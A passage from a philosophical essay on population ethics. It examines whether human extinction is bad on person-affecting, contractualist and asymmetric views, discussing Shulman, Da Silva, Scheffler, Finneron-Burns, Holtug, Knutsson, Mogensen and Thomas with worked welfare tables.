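The first concerns distant aliens. On standard physics, nothing we do can affect a distant galaxy faster than light could get there, which takes billions of years for the farthest galaxies we can reach. Everyone born there before our influence arrives is therefore a necessary person with respect to our choices today. The first faint radiation from Earth may begin to change who is born there, as the engineer's late evening did, but those already alive remain necessary people. If they live for centuries or longer, a civilization descended from ours has time to follow the radiation with helpful messages or to arrive in person. Shulman estimates that after billions of years there might be hundreds of billions of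 stars within a century of such contact.

Human survival might matter greatly even on a view that ignores future humans, because they could help aliens who will exist anyway. Suppose that, if we survive, our descendants might give 10^16 aliens one extra good year each. Even a 1 in 31,250 chance of this would have an expected benefit of 320 billion life-years, as much as everyone now alive would lose through extinction. Shulman acknowledges empirical doubts, including whether aliens exist and how many of them extend their lives. He also grants that the stakes would be lower than on a view that counts everyone, since most of those affected would probably still be contingent people.

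The argument's weakest assumption, when applied to extinction, is that our descendants would help aliens. A civilization that can reach other galaxies could also conquer the aliens living there. Shulman writes about influencing civilization so that it benefits aliens, which is as much a reason to improve what our descendants do as to make sure we have descendants. If they are as likely to harm aliens as to help them, and would do as much harm as good, the expected gain from our survival is zero however many aliens there are.

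This argument doesn't apply to every person-affecting view. A presentist counts only the aliens alive today, who would have to survive for thousands or millions of years before we could help them. The argument also relies on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of beneficiaries. People who hold a person-affecting view because they care about each individual's complaints may reject adding up welfare that way. But a necessitarian who maximizes expected welfare can't just assume that 320 billion life-years is the right total.

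Shulman's remaining possibility is *fission*, in which one person becomes two or more. Surgeons might transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body, or a computer might run many copies of a scanned mind. On one theory of personal identity, the people who result from fission existed all along and shared a single body until they separated. If so, and if every copy counts as a person who already exists, the number of necessary people could grow without limit, and most of the usual reasons for caring about the long-term future would return. On a rival theory, fission ends the original person and creates new ones, so the copies are contingent people and the possibility of fission makes little difference.

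The badness of human extinction might depend on which of these theories of personal identity is true, which is uncomfortable. Thornley presents this discomfort as an argument, but his main case doesn't rely on it. He thinks that questions of personal identity may have only answers we stipulate, not ones we discover, and that our obligations can't depend on a stipulation. His main argument is that person-affecting views either face versions of the total view's problems in fission cases or avoid them only by ceasing to be very person-affecting. If they face these problems, a view that never requires sacrifices to create happy strangers could require them so that existing people split into happy copies. Shulman's appeal to fission therefore makes survival matter more on the strict view, but gives up one of the main reasons people had for holding that view.

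### Compensating the people who die

If extinction is bad only because of what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway, a large enough benefit to those same people could outweigh the loss. In a case Da Silva describes, everyone now alive dies early, but first they enjoy a short period of well-being so intense that it exceeds what their lost years would have held. If an ordinary year is worth 1, someone who loses 40 of them but first gets a single year worth 50 has a better life overall. On a strict view that counts no one else, humanity's extinction in this case is an improvement.

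Da Silva describes the strict view as adding up gains and losses across existing people, which allows a worse case, in which some of them lose. Suppose half of the population died at once, losing 40 each, while the other half had a year worth 100 before dying. The gains would exceed the losses, so extinction would again count as an improvement, even though 4 billion people only lost by it. A defender could avoid this result by requiring that nobody end up worse off, but that doesn't help with the first version, in which everyone gains.

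In a gentler case, which Da Silva calls the Highest High, an intergalactic salesman offers a pill that raises everyone alive to the highest possible level of flourishing but also makes them infertile. He will provide it only if everyone agrees to take it, and everyone does. Nobody dies early, and humanity ends when the last of them dies. Da Silva thinks it is far from obvious that this is the worst outcome available. In contrast, the philosopher Larry Temkin, considering a similar case, thought it would be terrible for us to take a pill that gave each of us 120 wonderful years but led to human extinction, even if taking it was better for everyone who ever lived.

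Da Silva doesn't hold the strict view. He thinks that the happiness of people who never exist is a real loss, though a loss to nobody, and that benefits to the living could outweigh it on the total view too. Compensated extinction is therefore a puzzle for almost any theory that adds up welfare, but the theories differ in how much compensation they require. On the total view with our benchmark, each of the 8 billion people alive would have to gain as much as 100 million ordinary years would give them. Da Silva concedes that humans as they are probably couldn't enjoy enough to make up for even millions of years of ordinary human history. On the strict view, each person who dies early needs to gain only a little more than 40 years' worth, and in the case of the pill, where nobody dies early, any benefit is enough. If the salesman offered everyone one slightly nicer afternoon in exchange for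 their fertility, the strict view would favour accepting, provided they wouldn't miss having children.

The obvious reply is that people have rights. Someone who released a gas that gave everyone a year of ecstasy and then killed them would wrong all of them, however good the year was, because they never agreed to the exchange. This fits with a person-affecting view, since the rights belong to people who exist. (Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles we act on, can say something similar.) But the reply doesn't cover the Highest High, where everyone consents. Babies can't consent, and 8 billion people have never agreed about anything. That is a good reason to doubt that the case could happen, but it doesn't settle what we should think if it did.

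Rights also govern what people may do to one another, and compensated extinction could happen without anyone causing it. Suppose dust from a passing comet had the same effect as the gas. This would violate no one's rights, but we could still ask whether it would be better if the dust never reached us. To answer, someone who holds the strict view has to return to how well people's lives go.

A defender might deny that a year of ecstasy could make up for 40 lost years. Many people want to bring up their children and finish their work, and no feeling is a substitute for having done so. This seems true of most actual people, and it makes such compensation much less plausible. But Da Silva uses "utility" for whatever is valuable in life, so he can stipulate that the short life contains more of it.

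The remaining option is to accept the verdict. If the comet gives everyone a better life than they would otherwise have had, and no one who would have existed anyway is worse off, a strict person-affecting theorist can ask whom we should feel sorry for. I don't think there is an answer within the strict view.

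## Extinction without killing

Humanity could also die out without anyone dying early. If births stopped tomorrow, everyone now alive could still live out a normal life, and the last of them would die in the early part of the next century. Existing people would keep the 320 billion life-years that a catastrophe tomorrow would take from them. On a view that counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, such an extinction could be bad only because of something other than early death.

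In *A good exit*, Handfield offers a way to find out what that might be. We hold fixed the events close to a person's own life, vary only whether humanity ends soon or much later, and see whether her life goes better or worse. By this test, the famine and fighting that might accompany a collapse give us no reason to prolong the species, because we should spare people famine whether or not their species survives. Our reason to rescue the last person alive is not a reason to prolong the species either, since it would be just as strong if she had a billion neighbours.

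### Three ways to die out

If everyone died in their sleep at the same instant, each person would lose 40 years of life on average, just as they might if they alone had died that night. Unlike ordinary deaths, these 8 billion deaths would leave nobody to grieve, but they would also leave nobody to finish what the dead had begun.

If everyone instead became infertile overnight, with no other effect on their health, nobody's life would be shorter. People who wanted children or grandchildren would immediately suffer a large loss. Everyone would have to live knowing that humanity was ending, and the youngest would have to grow old with nobody younger to look after them.

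Humanity could also end because everyone freely decides not to have children. Nobody would then miss out on a child she wanted, but how bad the result is for them depends on how they decide. They might agree to let humanity end. Or each might separately decide not to raise a child while hoping that other people will. In that case everyone might regret the result, even though each person only made an ordinary private choice. A childless novelist who hoped for readers in 2200 would be worse off because of what other people chose.

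A free decision of this kind would also take about half a century to complete. A girl of five can't take part in it now, but humanity will die out only if she too decides against children when she grows up. The youngest people would face the hardest old age, but they would also be the last who could still choose to have children, a choice they would not have if everyone were infertile.

### Growing old with nobody younger

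The table shows the practical hardship after the last birth, using the simple population from earlier. That population has 100 million people at each age, and everyone dies at 80.

| Years since the last birth | Under 20 | 20 to 64 | 65 and over | People of working age for each older person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 billion | 4.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 |
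| 40 | 0 | 2.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.3 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 1 billion | 0 |

For the first 20 years the burden on working people would shrink, because there would be as many of them as before and fewer and fewer children to feed and teach. But after 60 years there would be three older people for each person of working age, and after 65 years, people past normal retirement age would have to run every farm, hospital and power station.

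The effects could reach older people much sooner. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) describes how young people who expect no care in their own old age might become less willing to support their elders, and those elders might in turn do less for people older still. Any view that counts existing people can count this hardship in full. But preparation could reduce it, for instance with the caregiver robots that Scheffler imagines. If the robots were good enough, infertility might not make anyone less comfortable, and the question of what else is bad about it would remain.

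### Who could object

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that contractualism supports very few of the usual reasons for thinking extinction wrong. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. An objection to a principle has to concern what the principle would mean for some individual, and small objections from many people do not add up to a large one.

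Suppose someone proposes a principle that permits us to let humanity die out. Finneron-Burns considers four possible grounds for rejecting it.

One objection to extinction, that millions of people would never be born, fails for the reason that motivates the Asymmetry, which is that there is no victim to complain. If we act on a principle that permits extinction, those people never exist, and if we don't, they exist and have nothing to object to. The number of people makes no difference, since their objections can't be added together.

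The loss of rational life and civilization also fails as a ground for objecting to extinction, because nobody would be left to miss it. A living physicist may be distressed that her work will come to nothing, but if she objects to that, she is objecting to what extinction does to her.

The other two grounds are the pain and death of existing people and the psychological trauma that extinction might cause them. Both easily qualify, because a particular person suffers the harm and can cite it as an objection. Finneron-Burns concludes that only these two grounds could make extinction wrong.

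Anyone could reject a principle that let other people kill her in her sleep, so causing a sudden, painless extinction would be wrong even though nobody would suffer. Sterilizing people against their will would also be wrong, at least because of the distress it would cause. But if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody minded the result, neither objection would apply, and human extinction would involve no wrong.

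Somebody would usually mind if humanity ended because everyone remained childless. A novelist who wanted readers in 2200, for example, could object to a principle that permits this. But people whom a stricter principle would require to have children could object to that principle. An unwanted pregnancy and twenty years of unwanted parenthood are much heavier burdens than the loss of future readers, so the novelist's objection probably fails. Remaining childless could therefore be permissible even if it ends humanity and makes some people unhappy.

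A harder case for Finneron-Burns is a drug in the water supply that makes everyone infertile and glad about it. It causes no pain, death or trauma, yet secretly adding it would surely be wrong. A contractualist can say it is wrong because nobody agreed to it, just as nobody agreed to the gas that gave people a year of ecstasy before killing them. Lack of consent is a third ground for objection, beyond the two that Finneron-Burns accepts, unless we define "trauma" very broadly. But it is still an objection that living people make on their own behalf.

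Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think she excludes the unborn too quickly. They argue that nothing in contractualism rules out a claim to be brought into existence. They draw on Parfit's late suggestion that existing can be good for someone even if it is not *better* for them than never existing. If so, failing to create a happy person would withhold something good, which might be the basis for a claim.

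The obvious difficulty with such a claim is that if we ignore it, nobody ever has it. But even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, the verdict on voluntary extinction might not change. Contractualists compare objections one at a time, so each possible child's claim would have to outweigh the objection of the woman who would have to bear that child. If claims were that strong, much ordinary family planning would also be wrong.

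All this concerns whether people act wrongly. If a natural virus made everyone infertile, there might be nobody to blame, but the news could still ruin the lives of people who heard it.

### Depending on people one will never meet

Scheffler examines how such news would affect people. He uses "the afterlife" to mean only that other people will go on living after one's own death, and he thinks most of us rely on this more than we realize. In lectures later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die.

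Scheffler predicts that few people would dismiss this on the grounds that they would be dead by then, or weigh the joys the asteroid would prevent against the miseries to decide whether to welcome it. Most would be dismayed, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. Someone looking for a cure for cancer, for example, would have much less reason to continue, because success may be a long way off and its value lies in helping large numbers of people for a long time. Yet scientists cheerfully do this kind of work while expecting to die before it succeeds, so everyone else's death would undermine the project in a way that their own does not.

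The asteroid also kills the reader's family and friends, which could explain much of the horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody in this world has to die early, but people become apathetic and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on James's details, but his *afterlife conjecture* is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to take part in them, and become emotionally detached from them. He suspects that this could extend to reading a novel or eating an excellent meal, because we may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations. Relief from severe pain would still matter, and he thinks friendship would too.

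He then compares this with the fact that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, which troubles hardly anyone. In the infertile world, people live as long as they would have anyway, and the only difference is that no new people are born. If we would find that world catastrophic, in one respect the birth of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Scheffler attributes this mostly to dependence rather than altruism, since we need there to be future people for our own lives to go well.

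If he is right, even a strict person-affecting view can treat an extinction that shortens no lives as a serious harm, because the people harmed are alive. Suppose their despair took away a tenth of the value of every remaining year. For 8 billion people with 40 years left each, the loss would equal 32 billion life-years, as much as the early deaths of 800 million people but only a tenth of the loss if everyone died tomorrow. Infertility would match that loss only if it made the rest of everyone's life worth nothing.

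Extinction might do this kind of harm even to people who never find out about it. Scheffler imagines a powerful being who could either restore humanity's future or give us a drug that makes us falsely believe in one. He thinks we would not regard these as equally good ways of making our activities matter again. This suggests we believe the value of what we do depends on people actually coming after us. If we are right, a researcher who dies in her sleep with everyone else loses both her remaining years and much of the point of the decades she spent on a cure. But Scheffler admits that his conjecture is only about what people would believe, and they might be mistaken.

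### Would the despair be justified, and would it last?

Nobody has tested the conjecture. Scheffler grants that novelists have no special authority about how people would behave. In the experiments described earlier, participants judged how bad mass sterilization would be, but did not say whether they would still get up and go to work.

Some of the despair might be fear of growing old without care. Scheffler accepts this, but he finds it incredible that people with reliable robots to care for them would face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. He is less convincing on whether people would get used to it. Those who grew up knowing they were the last generation would never have expected humanity to continue, and might treat its end much as we treat our own mortality. Scheffler replies that they might lack confidence in the value of their activities from the start.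 That is possible, but he gives little reason to expect it.

Scheffler himself cites some evidence that people recover from losses better than one would think. The philosopher Dan Moller draws on findings that people are surprisingly resilient after a partner dies. Scheffler replies that Moller is discussing losses that have already happened, while he is discussing losses still to come. But the last generation would have sixty or seventy years to adjust to a single piece of news. If the despair lifted after five years, the loss in the example above would be 4 billion life-years, about an eighth of what it would be if the despair lasted all 40 years.

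In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman asks how people *ought* to react. He imagines an artist, Alice, carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and only that night's visitors will ever see or hear about it. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will enjoy the sculpture just as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value the work any less.

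He argues that most projects are like Alice's in this way, because people mainly choose jobs and hobbies that affect people who already exist. Those who work for the distant future could find something else equally meaningful to do. The lack of future generations therefore need not make anyone's life worse overall, though lamenting it may still be appropriate. In *Scheffler's “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, Gray (2017) similarly thinks that people in an infertile world might come to value different things and still find value and meaning in their lives.

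These are good reasons to doubt that almost everything would lose its point. But the substitution is much easier for some people than for others. A cancer researcher of 25 can retrain as a nurse, while one of 70 has already spent her working life on the cure. Many projects aimed at existing people also depend on new people being born. The last primary school would close within about 12 years, and parenthood, probably the most common long project, would be closed to anyone who had not already started. Timmerman also assumes that society continues to function, which leaves out the hardship shown in the table. And people who despaired without good reason would still be miserable, so a view that counts how existing people fare has to count that misery.

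### Whether the date matters

On the best current evidence, the universe will not support life forever, so some generation will have to be the last, and extinction can only be postponed. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal standpoint that favours no generation over another, it makes no obvious difference when humanity ends. If being the last generation harms people as much as the loss of 32 billion life-years, that harm will occur once, whether they live in this century or 10,000 years from now.

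Lenman compares our dismay at imminent extinction to that of a couple who had planned on having children and discover that they can't. He thinks we have good reason to prefer that humanity end later, because we want successors who will remember us and continue our work. But we have this reason as members of this generation, and other considerations can outweigh it.

Lenman's impersonal claim needs some qualification even if we give no weight to additional happy lives. A later ending might be gentler or affect fewer people. If only 800 million people were alive at the end, the loss from being last would fall to a tenth, or 3.2 billion life-years. The date itself may not matter, but we would have an impersonal reason to wait for a better ending if we expected one. Cholbi (2015) argues in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* that people whose values are quite different from those Scheffler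 describes would also have reason to hope that humanity continues, and he takes this to count against Lenman too.

Handfield accepts that every possible history contains a last generation but points out that the reasons concerning particular people all favour delaying it. If our generation has children, we escape the misfortune of being last. Our children may suffer it instead, but they would not otherwise have existed, so as long as their lives are worth living, we have not made them worse off. Delay is therefore better for someone and worse for nobody, and the same will be true when our children decide whether to have children.

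But these reasons don't accumulate over time. Suppose only the last generation suffers the 32-billion-year loss. Extending humanity from one generation to two spares the first generation that loss, and extending it to fifty does no more for that generation. The other 48 extensions benefit only people who would never have existed if humanity had ended after the first generation. People alive now therefore have a strong reason of this kind to want humanity to outlast them by a good margin, but almost none to care whether it lasts 10,000 years or a million.

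Scheffler thinks our actual attitudes are much like this. He recalls the nine-year-old in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The joke works because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks that if the universe were going to end soon after the boy's death, the boy might have a point.

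## Asymmetric views and the misery of future people

Delaying extinction is worse for some people, because some of those born in the meantime will have lives that are not worth living. In any large population a few children suffer from painful diseases that kill them young, and a longer history will contain more of these children. Under the Asymmetry, their lives count against the future, but happy lives don't count in its favour. The Asymmetry therefore seems to imply that a painless extinction would be an improvement.

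### Holtug's last inhabitants

The philosopher Nils Holtug set out this implication in 2004. In his example, the last few people on Earth can either repopulate it or have no children, and they will be equally happy either way. If they repopulate, they will have billions of descendants, of whom perhaps one in 100,000 will be miserable. *Do not go gentle* (Mogensen 2021) quotes Holtug's reasoning that, on the Asymmetry, this misery would count against creating the miserable people, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". Letting humanity die out would then be better. Holtug found this conclusion hard to believe and offered it as an objection to the Asymmetry.

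At his rate of one in 100,000, the benchmark future of 10^16 people would contain 100 billion miserable lives, about 12 times the number of people alive today. If misery simply adds up and nothing offsets it, even a violent extinction might be an improvement. Killing everyone tomorrow would take 320 billion life-years from existing people, and the miserable lives would outweigh that if each were as bad as losing a little over three good years. If humanity could expect only four more centuries, with 40 billion people, there would be 400,000 miserable lives, and each would have to be as bad as losing 800,000 good years. So on this way of counting, the longer and larger the future would be, the stronger the case for ending it now.

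One defence of the Asymmetry is that Holtug's example doesn't isolate welfare. Knutsson (2015), drawing on the philosopher Christopher Meacham, points out that Holtug meant to compare outcomes by welfare alone. But only one of his outcomes includes the end of a species, its traditions and its accumulated knowledge, and readers who prefer survival may be responding to those losses. If so, their preference is a reason to doubt that only welfare matters, and the Asymmetry doesn't include that view.

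Meacham suggests a cleaner case, in which a deity chooses between two worlds full of well-off people who will have descendants forever. The only difference is that one world contains two extra people, one arbitrarily happy and the other with a life just barely not worth living. Under Meacham's own asymmetric theory, the deity should leave these two out, and Meacham no longer finds that verdict wrong when humanity survives either way.

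In another of Knutsson's cases, the last 100 people on Earth can have no children, or they can have descendants who will all live good lives and freely let humanity end ten generations later. In a further case, humanity ends after ten generations either way, but with 100 people in each generation or with 200. These cases test whether additional happy lives make an outcome better, but they contain no misery, so they don't test whether a little misery should outweigh a great deal of happiness. Meacham's pair does test this, though with one miserable person for every happy one. Knutsson mentions a version with 100,000 happy people and one whose life is slightly bad, which is closer to Holtug's example. It seems harder to believe that the deity should refuse to create that group, and the end of humanity can't be the reason it seems harder.

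### Less bad than continued existence

Knutsson (2022), for one, does not see Holtug's conclusion as an embarrassment. He starts from the view that human extinction "would be less bad than continued existence". His reasons are that some people suffer horrors, the quality of human life is low, humans harm other beings, and human survival may make still worse outcomes more likely.

He chooses his comparative wording deliberately. The views he has in mind "are not that extinction would be a good thing", and they don't involve wanting it or gloating over it. The basis he finds most appealing is concern for those who are, or would be, really badly off. (The philosopher Hermann Vetter went further in 1968, saying that if humanity vanished painlessly in a millionth of a second, he would regard it as "the attainment of Nirvana".)

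Knutsson asks what someone who thinks extinction would be less bad may do about it, without trying to prove that view. He considers only moderate acts, leaving out killing everyone, forced sterilization and sabotage. Such a person might argue that governments should spend less on colonizing space and more on preventing violence today. She might accept a slightly higher risk of extinction from a biotechnology that could relieve a lot of illness. Or she might favour a firmer response to an invasion than someone whose main worry is that the war could escalate to extinction.

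Knutsson argues that publishing a book or advising a government is normally permissible, so it should be permissible for people with these views too, unless something about them makes it wrong. He considers the objections that their views are extremist or dangerous and that they would be infiltrating the institutions they work for, and finds these objections weak. Many people who want to prevent extinction could agree with him, since they can allow someone to argue for a policy without thinking the policy is right.

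Whether extinction would be less bad depends partly on facts that Knutsson's paper leaves open. Without humans there would be no factory farms, for example, but wild animals would still suffer. The answer also depends on how far happiness can make up for misery. Holtug's argument assumes that, on the Asymmetry, happiness can't make up for any misery.

### When bad and neutral don't add up to bad

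Mogensen thinks this assumption is mistaken. He accepts the Asymmetry, but to conclude that a future with both happy and miserable lives is worse overall, Holtug also needs the principle that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. Mogensen, following Frick, calls this the *Decomposition Principle*.

The principle would follow by arithmetic if adding happy people had zero value, since adding zero to a negative number leaves it negative. But defenders of neutrality say that the outcomes with and without these people are incommensurate, and incommensurate things don't add up like numbers. Mogensen shows this with three outcomes.

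| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two slightly good lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad and one very good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Written as lists of welfare levels, these are (5, none, none), (5, 1, 1) and (5, −1, 5). The last two contain the same people. Of these two, (5, −1, 5) seems better, because Beom-seok is worse off by 2 but Csaba is better off by 4. Neutrality implies that (5, none, none) is not better than (5, 1, 1), because (5, 1, 1) only adds two lives worth living.

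Suppose, as Holtug claims, that adding nobody is better than adding the mixture, so (5, none, none) is better than (5, −1, 5). Since (5, −1, 5) is better than (5, 1, 1), it follows that (5, none, none) is better than (5, 1, 1), which contradicts neutrality. So adding the mixture doesn't make things worse, even though it adds one bad life and one whose addition is neutral.

Adding these two people doesn't make things better either. If (5, −1, 5) were better than (5, none, none), then (5, 5, 5), which is better still, would also be better than (5, none, none), and neutrality rules that out. So (5, −1, 5) and (5, none, none) are incommensurate. Southan's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, draws the same conclusion. On this reading, the Asymmetry does not imply that Holtug's last inhabitants would make the world worse by having children.

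The argument assumes that "better than" is *transitive*, meaning that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. It also assumes that Csaba's gain outweighs Beom-seok's loss. This seems reasonable with these numbers and even more so with Holtug's, which compare 99,999 people at 5 and one at −1 with the same 100,000 people all at 1. The first outcome has nearly five times the total, and only one person is worse off in it.

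But the same reasoning can also apply to futures with much more misery. Suppose half of all future people would have lives at 5 and half at −4, for an average of 0.5. Anyone who compares outcomes containing the same people by their total welfare must prefer this to everyone living at 0.1. Neutrality implies that extinction is not better than adding people at 0.1, so extinction is also not better than a future in which half of all lives are miserable. Many people would not take the reasoning this far, because they would rather everyone had a life barely worth living than that half were miserable. How much misery a future can contain without being worse than extinction therefore depends on how much extra weight one gives to misery.

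Someone who gives misery absolute priority won't accept even the comparison in the table. Karl Popper once claimed that pleasure can't outweigh pain, and on a view like that, (5, −1, 5) is worse than (5, 1, 1) because it contains a miserable life. Mogensen's reply shows that someone can accept the Asymmetry without welcoming extinction. But it gives people who give misery absolute priority no reason to reject Holtug's conclusion, and it doesn't answer Knutsson's points about the harm people do to animals.

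### Pain within a single life

The same argument counts against Benatar's view that coming into existence always harms the person who exists. He holds that a person's pain makes her life worse for her than never existing, but her pleasure doesn't make it better, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that everyone would have been better off never existing.

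Mogensen imagines Davina, whose life might have two periods, one of bliss (5) and one of mild suffering (−1). He compares this life, (5, −1), with a life of mild pleasure and no suffering, (1, 1). Benatar accepts that a life without suffering would be no worse than never existing. But (5, −1) seems better than (1, 1), because most of us would put up with a little pain for a lot more pleasure. If never existing were better for Davina than (5, −1), it would also be better than (1, 1), which Benatar denies. Mogensen concludes that Benatar should give up the claim that existence is always a harm.

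Benatar could avoid this by denying that any pleasure makes up for pain within a life. He would then have to say that someone who gains years of happiness along with a headache is worse off overall. Few people judge their own lives that way. Roberts finds the general antinatalist verdict highly implausible too. She asks how having a third child could make things worse if that child's existence made nobody else worse off.

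### Neutrality that cancels too much

Mogensen's reply relies on greedy neutrality, which Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, regards as an objection to neutrality.

His example begins with Afryea living alone at 5, or (5, none). Adding Beom-seok at 1 gives (5, 1), which neutrality says isn't worse. The outcome (4, 4) seems better than (5, 1), since the same two people have more welfare in total and share it equally. If (5, none) were better than (4, 4), it would also be better than (5, 1), which neutrality rules out. So (4, 4) cannot be worse than (5, none). Yet Afryea is one unit worse off in (4, 4), and the only other change is a supposedly neutral addition.

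Greediness can also cancel good things, as Mogensen shows by comparing (5, none) with (6, 1). Afryea gains a unit when Beom-seok is added. But (5, 5) is more equal than (6, 1) and has a higher total, so it seems better. Neutrality implies that (5, 5) is not better than (5, none), so (6, 1) can't be better than (5, none) either, and adding Beom-seok has cancelled Afryea's gain.

Mogensen concludes that extinction might not be worse than survival, even if every future life is worth living and other values favour survival, because neutral additions might cancel those values. This is a problem for Frick, who combines neutrality with the view that humanity has final value. Neutral additions may also cancel a more basic consideration, the loss to people who die.

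In a simple example, one present person represents everyone alive now and one later person represents everyone who would come after. Extinction cuts the present person's life short, so her lifetime wellbeing is 3 instead of 5.

| Outcome | Present person | Later person |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3 | never exists |
| Survival | 5 | 5 |
| Early death, then a wonderful life | 3 | 100 |
| Early death, then a slightly good life | 3 | 1 |

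Neutrality implies that survival (5, 5) isn't better than extinction (3, none), even though survival seems obviously better because the present person gains 2 and nobody loses. The outcome (3, 100) is better than (5, 5), since the same two people exist in both and one gains 95 while the other loses 2. So if survival were better than extinction, (3, 100) would also be better than (3, none). That contradicts neutrality, because the only difference between those two outcomes is the addition of a happy person.

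Survival isn't worse than extinction either. Both people are better off in (5, 5) than in (3, 1), so if extinction were better than survival, (3, none) would be better than (3, 1), which neutrality also rules out. Survival and extinction are not equally good, because then (3, 100), which is better than survival, would also be better than extinction. They are therefore incommensurate.

The argument works even if the outcome (3, 100) is impossible, as long as we can compare it with the others. The later person's number also need not be so high. The 320 billion life-years that everyone alive now would lose come to about 17 minutes for each of the 10^16 people in the benchmark future. Suppose everyone now alive dies tomorrow but those later people somehow exist anyway, each with an extra 20 minutes of good life. If total welfare decides between outcomes with the same people, this is better than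 survival. But it differs from extinction only in adding happy people, so it isn't better than extinction, and therefore neither is survival.

One could object that giving people 20 minutes each can't make up for 8 billion early deaths, however many people benefit. But we can imagine giving each of these people an extra century instead, since neutrality applies no matter how happy the added people are.

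A defender of neutrality can still say that some extinctions are worse than others. A plague that kills everyone tomorrow is worse than everyone living out a normal life without having children, since the same people exist either way and the plague cuts their lives short. A painful plague is also worse than a painless one. But none of these extinctions is worse than survival, because survival adds people. This view is strange because it implies that killing 8 billion people is worse than sterilizing them with their consent, but no worse than leaving them alone.

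The most direct response is to give up neutrality, as Broome does. According to Mogensen, Broome also argues that neutrality was attractive because it seemed to let us ignore changes in population when deciding what to do, but we can't ignore them if adding people can cancel other goods and evils.

Others keep neutrality and try to accommodate its greediness. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argues in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) that the intuition survives Broome's objections if we interpret it correctly. Frick proposed in 2022 that whether one outcome is better than another can depend on which other outcomes are available. On his proposal, (5, none) is better than (4, 4) when those are the only options. Adding Beom-seok at 1 is not worse than adding nobody when those are the only options, but it is worse when we could have given him 4, because that would treat him unjustly.

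Mogensen replies that these outcomes might arise without anyone choosing among them. If a comet rather than a person determined whether Beom-seok existed, no one would treat him unjustly. It is hard to see why (4, 4) should be worse than (5, none) if somebody chooses between them but not if nobody does.

A strict person-affecting view avoids the problem by denying that "better than" is transitive. Its proponents can say that survival is better than extinction because the present person gains 2, and that (3, 100) is better than survival because the same people exist and have more welfare in total. But they deny that (3, 100) is better than extinction, since the only person who exists in both outcomes fares equally well in each. This preserves the natural verdict that killing everyone is terrible, provided we can make sense of judgments that don't form a single ranking.

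### Thomas's choices between pairs

Thomas tries to do this by asking which option we ought to choose. He agrees that "better than" is transitive, so he doesn't describe his verdicts as claims about which outcome is better. He starts by comparing two options at a time, and tests possible rules on examples in which Adam represents the current generation and Eve, Cain and Abel are possible future people.

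In his *mixed addition* case, we can leave Adam as the only person, with a welfare of 10, or also create Eve and Cain at 10 and Abel at −1. A simple version of the Asymmetry, the Harm Minimization View, implies that we should create no one. For each option, we add up how much better off the people who exist in it could have been, and we choose the option with the smallest total. If we create the three, the total is 1, because Abel is at −1 and the view treats never existing as a welfare of zero. If we don't, the total is zero, because Adam is at 10 either way. Applied to humanity, the rule would count every miserable future life and ignore all the happy ones, as Holtug feared.

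Thomas thinks this verdict is wrong. He uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that *require* an act and reasons that merely *justify* it. The happiness of Eve and Cain can't require us to create them, but it can justify doing so even though Abel will be miserable. We may therefore create the group or not if its members' lives would be good on average, but we ought not to create it if their lives would be bad on average.

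He supports this with a case about risk. Suppose we can create Eve with a life at 100, but there is a tiny chance that her life will be slightly bad. Hardly anyone thinks this chance makes it wrong to create her. Now suppose we can create three people, two with lives at 10 and one, chosen by chance, with a life at −1. For each person taken alone, the gamble looks good, because the average result is about 6.3. But we know in advance that one of them will be miserable, just as we know that some future people will be. If we may create each of them given the risk, it is hard to explain why we may not create all three.

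People who accept the Asymmetry disagree on two further questions. The first is whether we may create happy people when doing so makes existing people worse off. In Thomas's example, Adam can live alone at a welfare level of 10, or he can live with Eve and Cain, with all three at 9. On a *hard* view, we ought to choose the outcome where Adam lives alone. On a *soft* view, either choice is permissible.

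The hard view fits a case that Thomas credits to Roberts, in which we ought to feed a starving child rather than create a happy one. But the soft view fits better with the verdict on Abel. If happy lives can justify creating a miserable person, it is puzzling that they can't justify a small loss to Adam. Thomas adds that Roberts would permit us either to give Eve a one-in-three chance of existing at 10 (his example is a coin landing heads, tails or on its edge, which he treats as equally likely) or to make sure she exists at 9. That choice has the same structure as Adam's case, with chances in place of people. Thomas doesn't settle which view is right.

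The other question is whether it matters who the future people are. Suppose we can create Eve with welfare 1 or a different person with welfare 10, but not both. A *narrow* view permits either, because Eve has a good life and nobody else has a complaint. A *wide* view treats the two almost as if they were one person, as wide necessitarians do, and says that we ought to create the happier one. But Thomas notes a counterexample to the wide view, inspired by the philosopher David Boonin. If Eve is a horse with a good life for a horse, it doesn't seem wrong to create her rather than a human who would have higher welfare.

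### The wide, hard rule

Thomas works out one rule for each combination of answers. In a talk on the paper, he calls the "wide, hard" kind probably the most popular. (The rule comes from the 2019 working paper, which has extra material on hard views that he left out of the published article.)

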